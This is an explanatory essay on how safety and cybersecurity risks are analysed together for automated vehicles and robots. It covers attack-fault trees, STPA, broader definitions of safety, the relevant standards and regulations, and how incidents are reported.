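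An engineer can estimate how often a radar component will fail by testing many copies and counting the failures, because the causes of failure stay roughly the same from year to year. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues argue in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* that past data are of little value for attacks, because attackers keep changing their targets and methods. This seems right for a new attack on a particular car, but it may be too strong for routine crime. For example, a region where lorry drivers carried satellite jammers last year will probably have some this year.

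If traffic is close behind the car 20% of the time, only about one radar fault in five will occur at a dangerous moment. An attacker who wants a collision, however, can wait until another car is close. Low exposure therefore provides hardly any reassurance against such an attack, although it normally lowers the risk of a hazard that arises only in rare situations.

A second radar may not protect against spoofing, since an attacker who can send a false echo to one can probably send it to both. Kolb and colleagues describe an argument that an attack is very unlikely to do harm if it also requires several improbable, independent faults. They reply that the same is true of any event. The argument also holds only if the attacker can neither cause the faults nor wait for them. In another of their examples, an attacker triggers a fire alarm to release a safety lock, which makes an otherwise unlikely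 event a reliable first step in the attack.

Steiner and Liggesmeyer therefore assign probabilities to component failures and rate attacks as low, medium or high. Rating attacks this way avoids presenting guesses as measured probabilities. But an assessor can't combine a "medium" rating with a probability of one in 10 million, so comparing an attack with a fault still requires an estimate of how often the attack would succeed.

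### An attack-fault tree

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back through its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them are necessary. An attack tree has the same structure but starts with an attacker's goal. Kumar and Stoelinga (2017), in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees*, combine the two and use software to calculate probabilities over the possible sequences of events. Kolb and colleagues note that analysts can also use such trees to compare the time and cost of an attack with its likelihood.

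The tree for false braking can be very small. At the top is an OR gate with two branches, one for a radar fault and one for an attack. Under the attack branch is an AND gate, because somebody has to attempt an attack and the attempt has to succeed. If f is the rate of faults, a the rate of attempts and s the probability that an attempt succeeds, then, because these events are rare:

rate of false braking ≈ f + a × s

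The following numbers are invented. Suppose that f is 1 in 10 million per hour, as in the target for ASIL C, and that one attempt in five succeeds. The two branches contribute equally when

a = f / s = 0.0000001 / 0.2 = 0.0000005

or five attempts in 10 million vehicle-hours. A fleet that drives 40,000 hours a day takes 250 days to cover 10 million hours, so this is one attempt in 50 days. The table shows what happens to the same fleet at other rates.

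| Attempts | False brakings a year from faults | False brakings a year from attacks | Share from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1.5 | 0.2 | 12% |
| One in 50 days | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| One a day | 1.5 | 73 | 98% |

If attackers make one attempt a year, a radar that fails half as often would prevent 44% of false brakings. If they make one attempt a day, it would prevent about 1%, and the money would be better spent on making attacks fail. The right investment therefore depends almost entirely on the rate of attack attempts, a, which nobody measures well because a failed attempt may leave no trace and investigators may mistake a successful one for a fault.

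The calculation also treats all false brakings alike. If only one in five faults occurs when traffic is close behind, but attackers always choose such a moment, the two branches produce equal numbers of dangerous events at one attempt in 250 days, a lower rate of attack than the simple tree suggests.

*Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* extends the method so that an analyst can leave some quantities as parameters. This suits attacks better than treating a guess as a known value. A carmaker can't find out how often people will attack its cars next year, but it may be able to judge whether one attempt in 50 days is plausible.

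Larger trees need care because fault trees and attack trees treat OR gates differently. Suppose an attacker can use one method that succeeds with probability 0.2 or another that succeeds with probability 0.1. In a fault tree, both causes act by chance, so the combined probability is

0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.28

Kolb and colleagues explain that in an attack tree the attacker chooses the better method, so the chance of success is the maximum, 0.2. That is too low if the attacker can try both methods. A table by Stoelinga and colleagues gives the minimum instead, which would make sense for the attacker's cost but not for the chance of success. Software written for fault trees will calculate 0.28 in every case unless somebody specifies which branches are attacks.

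Kolb and colleagues reviewed 14 methods for analysing safety and security together. None has a special way to represent how safety and security affect each other, or a measure of the trade-off between them. Some methods don't distinguish faults from attacks, which lets analysts keep using existing software. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge that one may ask whether it matters if a fault or an attack causes a disruption. But without the distinction, an analyst can't use a tree to show that a lock which stops burglars also traps residents. Pekaric, Raschke and colleagues (2026) recommend attack-fault trees for exploring how safety and security problems interact in complex systems.

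### Starting from the unsafe action

In Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst asks which control actions would be unsafe, rather than which part might break or who might attack. In 2014 William Young and Leveson presented a version for security, STPA-Sec. They argued that safety and security both aim to prevent losses and differ mainly in whether somebody intends the loss. In their view, the analysis should start with the states the system may enter, because designers can control those but can't control who will attack.

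Shimizu and colleagues applied STPA to a car with automatic emergency braking. They first wrote five safety constraints, one of which requires the car to brake within a set time when an object ahead is within a set distance. They then went through four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- the controller gives the command when it shouldn't
- it doesn't give the command when it should
- the command comes too early or too late
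- the command stops too soon or lasts too long

One application of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identified 21 unsafe control actions, 14 of which concerned emergency braking, and 15 scenarios that could lead to such actions. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there is an unsafe control action, and the analyst can record it without knowing whether a radar fault, a bridge or a spoofer caused it. STPA can also find hazards that arise from interactions between parts that all work correctly, which an analysis of broken components would miss.

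The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is mixed. Shimizu and colleagues cite a comparison in which it identified more scenarios than fault tree analysis did. But in 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts consider how each component could fail. The two methods gave similar results on the same forward collision avoidance system. Both comparisons depend on the analysts' skill, and a longer list isn't always better, since it may include scenarios that would never happen.

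A stronger objection is that an engineer eventually has to name the cause to choose a defence. The instruction "don't brake when the road is clear" is correct, but an engineer can't tell from it whether to add a more reliable component, a radar that measures height or a check for false echoes. Christoph Schmittner and colleagues found limitations of this kind in 2016 when they used STPA-Sec on the battery system of a hybrid car, and they proposed changes to improve how it identifies security scenarios. Shimizu and colleagues also added causes back into their analysis. They collected known attacks on radar, cameras and lidar, sorted them into 11 types by effect, and matched them to their 15 scenarios, which gave 102 attack scenarios to test in simulation.

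STPA seems most useful as the first step. It can show that unnecessary hard braking is dangerous before anyone determines why it happens, and some defences, such as the half-second limit, need no further diagnosis. It doesn't provide the probabilities needed to decide which of the 102 scenarios to address first.

### A wider definition of safety

Koopman and Widen argue that the existing standards define safety too narrowly for vehicles without drivers. ISO 26262 covers only injuries to people caused by a malfunction. They write that in practice manufacturers reduce the risk from each hazard separately and then consider the vehicle safe, and that the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks. If the risks of false braking from the radar fault, the bridge and the attack are each just below an acceptable level, the total may be nearly three times that level.

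UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped to write, requires the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard strongly recommends adding up the risks, and it counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses.

Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which a limit on total risk is only one. If self-driving cars halved road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, total risk would fall, but many people would reject the result. Their definition of loss also includes harm to society at large, such as when a robotaxi stops safely but blocks a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, none of which definitely caused an injury. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin,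 a small, disadvantaged district.

The wider definition would also remove an inconsistency in how attacks and faults are assessed. When a whole fleet stops without a crash, an assessor using ISO/SAE 21434 counts the operational damage if an intruder caused it, but if a bug caused it, there is no harm under ISO 26262 because nobody was injured. The blocked ambulance is equally late in both cases, and Koopman and Widen sensibly hold that blame has no bearing on whether a loss occurred.

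The proposal makes the assessor's job harder to finish. It lists passengers switching from buses to robotaxis as a possible safety problem, because buses are much safer than cars. Even if this is a safety problem, an engineer can't fix it by changing the braking system. Somebody also needs the authority to decide which constraints go on the list, and the people affected may want incompatible things. For the narrower question of how to treat attacks and faults, counting the same losses in both analyses would be enough.

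### Rules for robots and cars

The main rules differ in which machines they cover and how they treat attacks. ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 apply only to road vehicles, so makers of other robots have to use other rules. ISO is reviewing ISO 21448, but the 2022 edition remains current.

| Rule | Machines | Treatment of attacks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installations | Cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety | February 2025 |
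| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles | Part of the argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe | Third edition, 2023 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles | Approval requires a system for managing cybersecurity risk | All new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including many robots | Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard | From 20 January 2027 |
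| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most products with software or a data connection | Security requirements, updates and reporting | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |

The ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, which include EU members but not the United States. It keeps security separate from ordinary safety approval, and its list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages. Manufacturers must report their monitoring results, including any new attacks, to the approval authority at least once a year.

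The Machinery Regulation treats the two sources together, requiring protection against both accidental and intentional corruption of the software and data on which safety depends. For a maker of warehouse robots, an intruder who raises the speed limit and a technician who does so by mistake therefore belong in the same assessment. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to that software, legitimate or not, which should help investigators tell an attack from a mistake.

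Self-driving cars that need EU type approval fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because UN Regulation 155 already covers their security. A delivery robot on the pavement will generally come under both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. The robot and the car may have the same lidar with the same weakness, but their makers must follow different rules and report to different authorities.

### What incident reports record

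Better reports of attacks would help an assessor estimate the attempt rate in an attack-fault tree. In the United States, an NHTSA order has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA last revised the order in June 2025. The form has fields for the place, the weather, the vehicle's speed, the injuries and whether the automated system was in use, but none for a malicious cause and none that separates a fault from a functional insufficiency. A company can mention interference in its written description of the crash, but it can ask NHTSA to keep that description confidential.

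The order also covers crashes but not near misses. If a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver behind stops in time, the company normally has nothing to report. An analyst who searched the published data for spoofed radars and found none would therefore learn very little.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, even if nobody has been hurt. This should produce better records of attacks, but only of attacks the manufacturer recognises. If its engineers conclude that a false echo came from a bridge, they won't report it as an exploited vulnerability.
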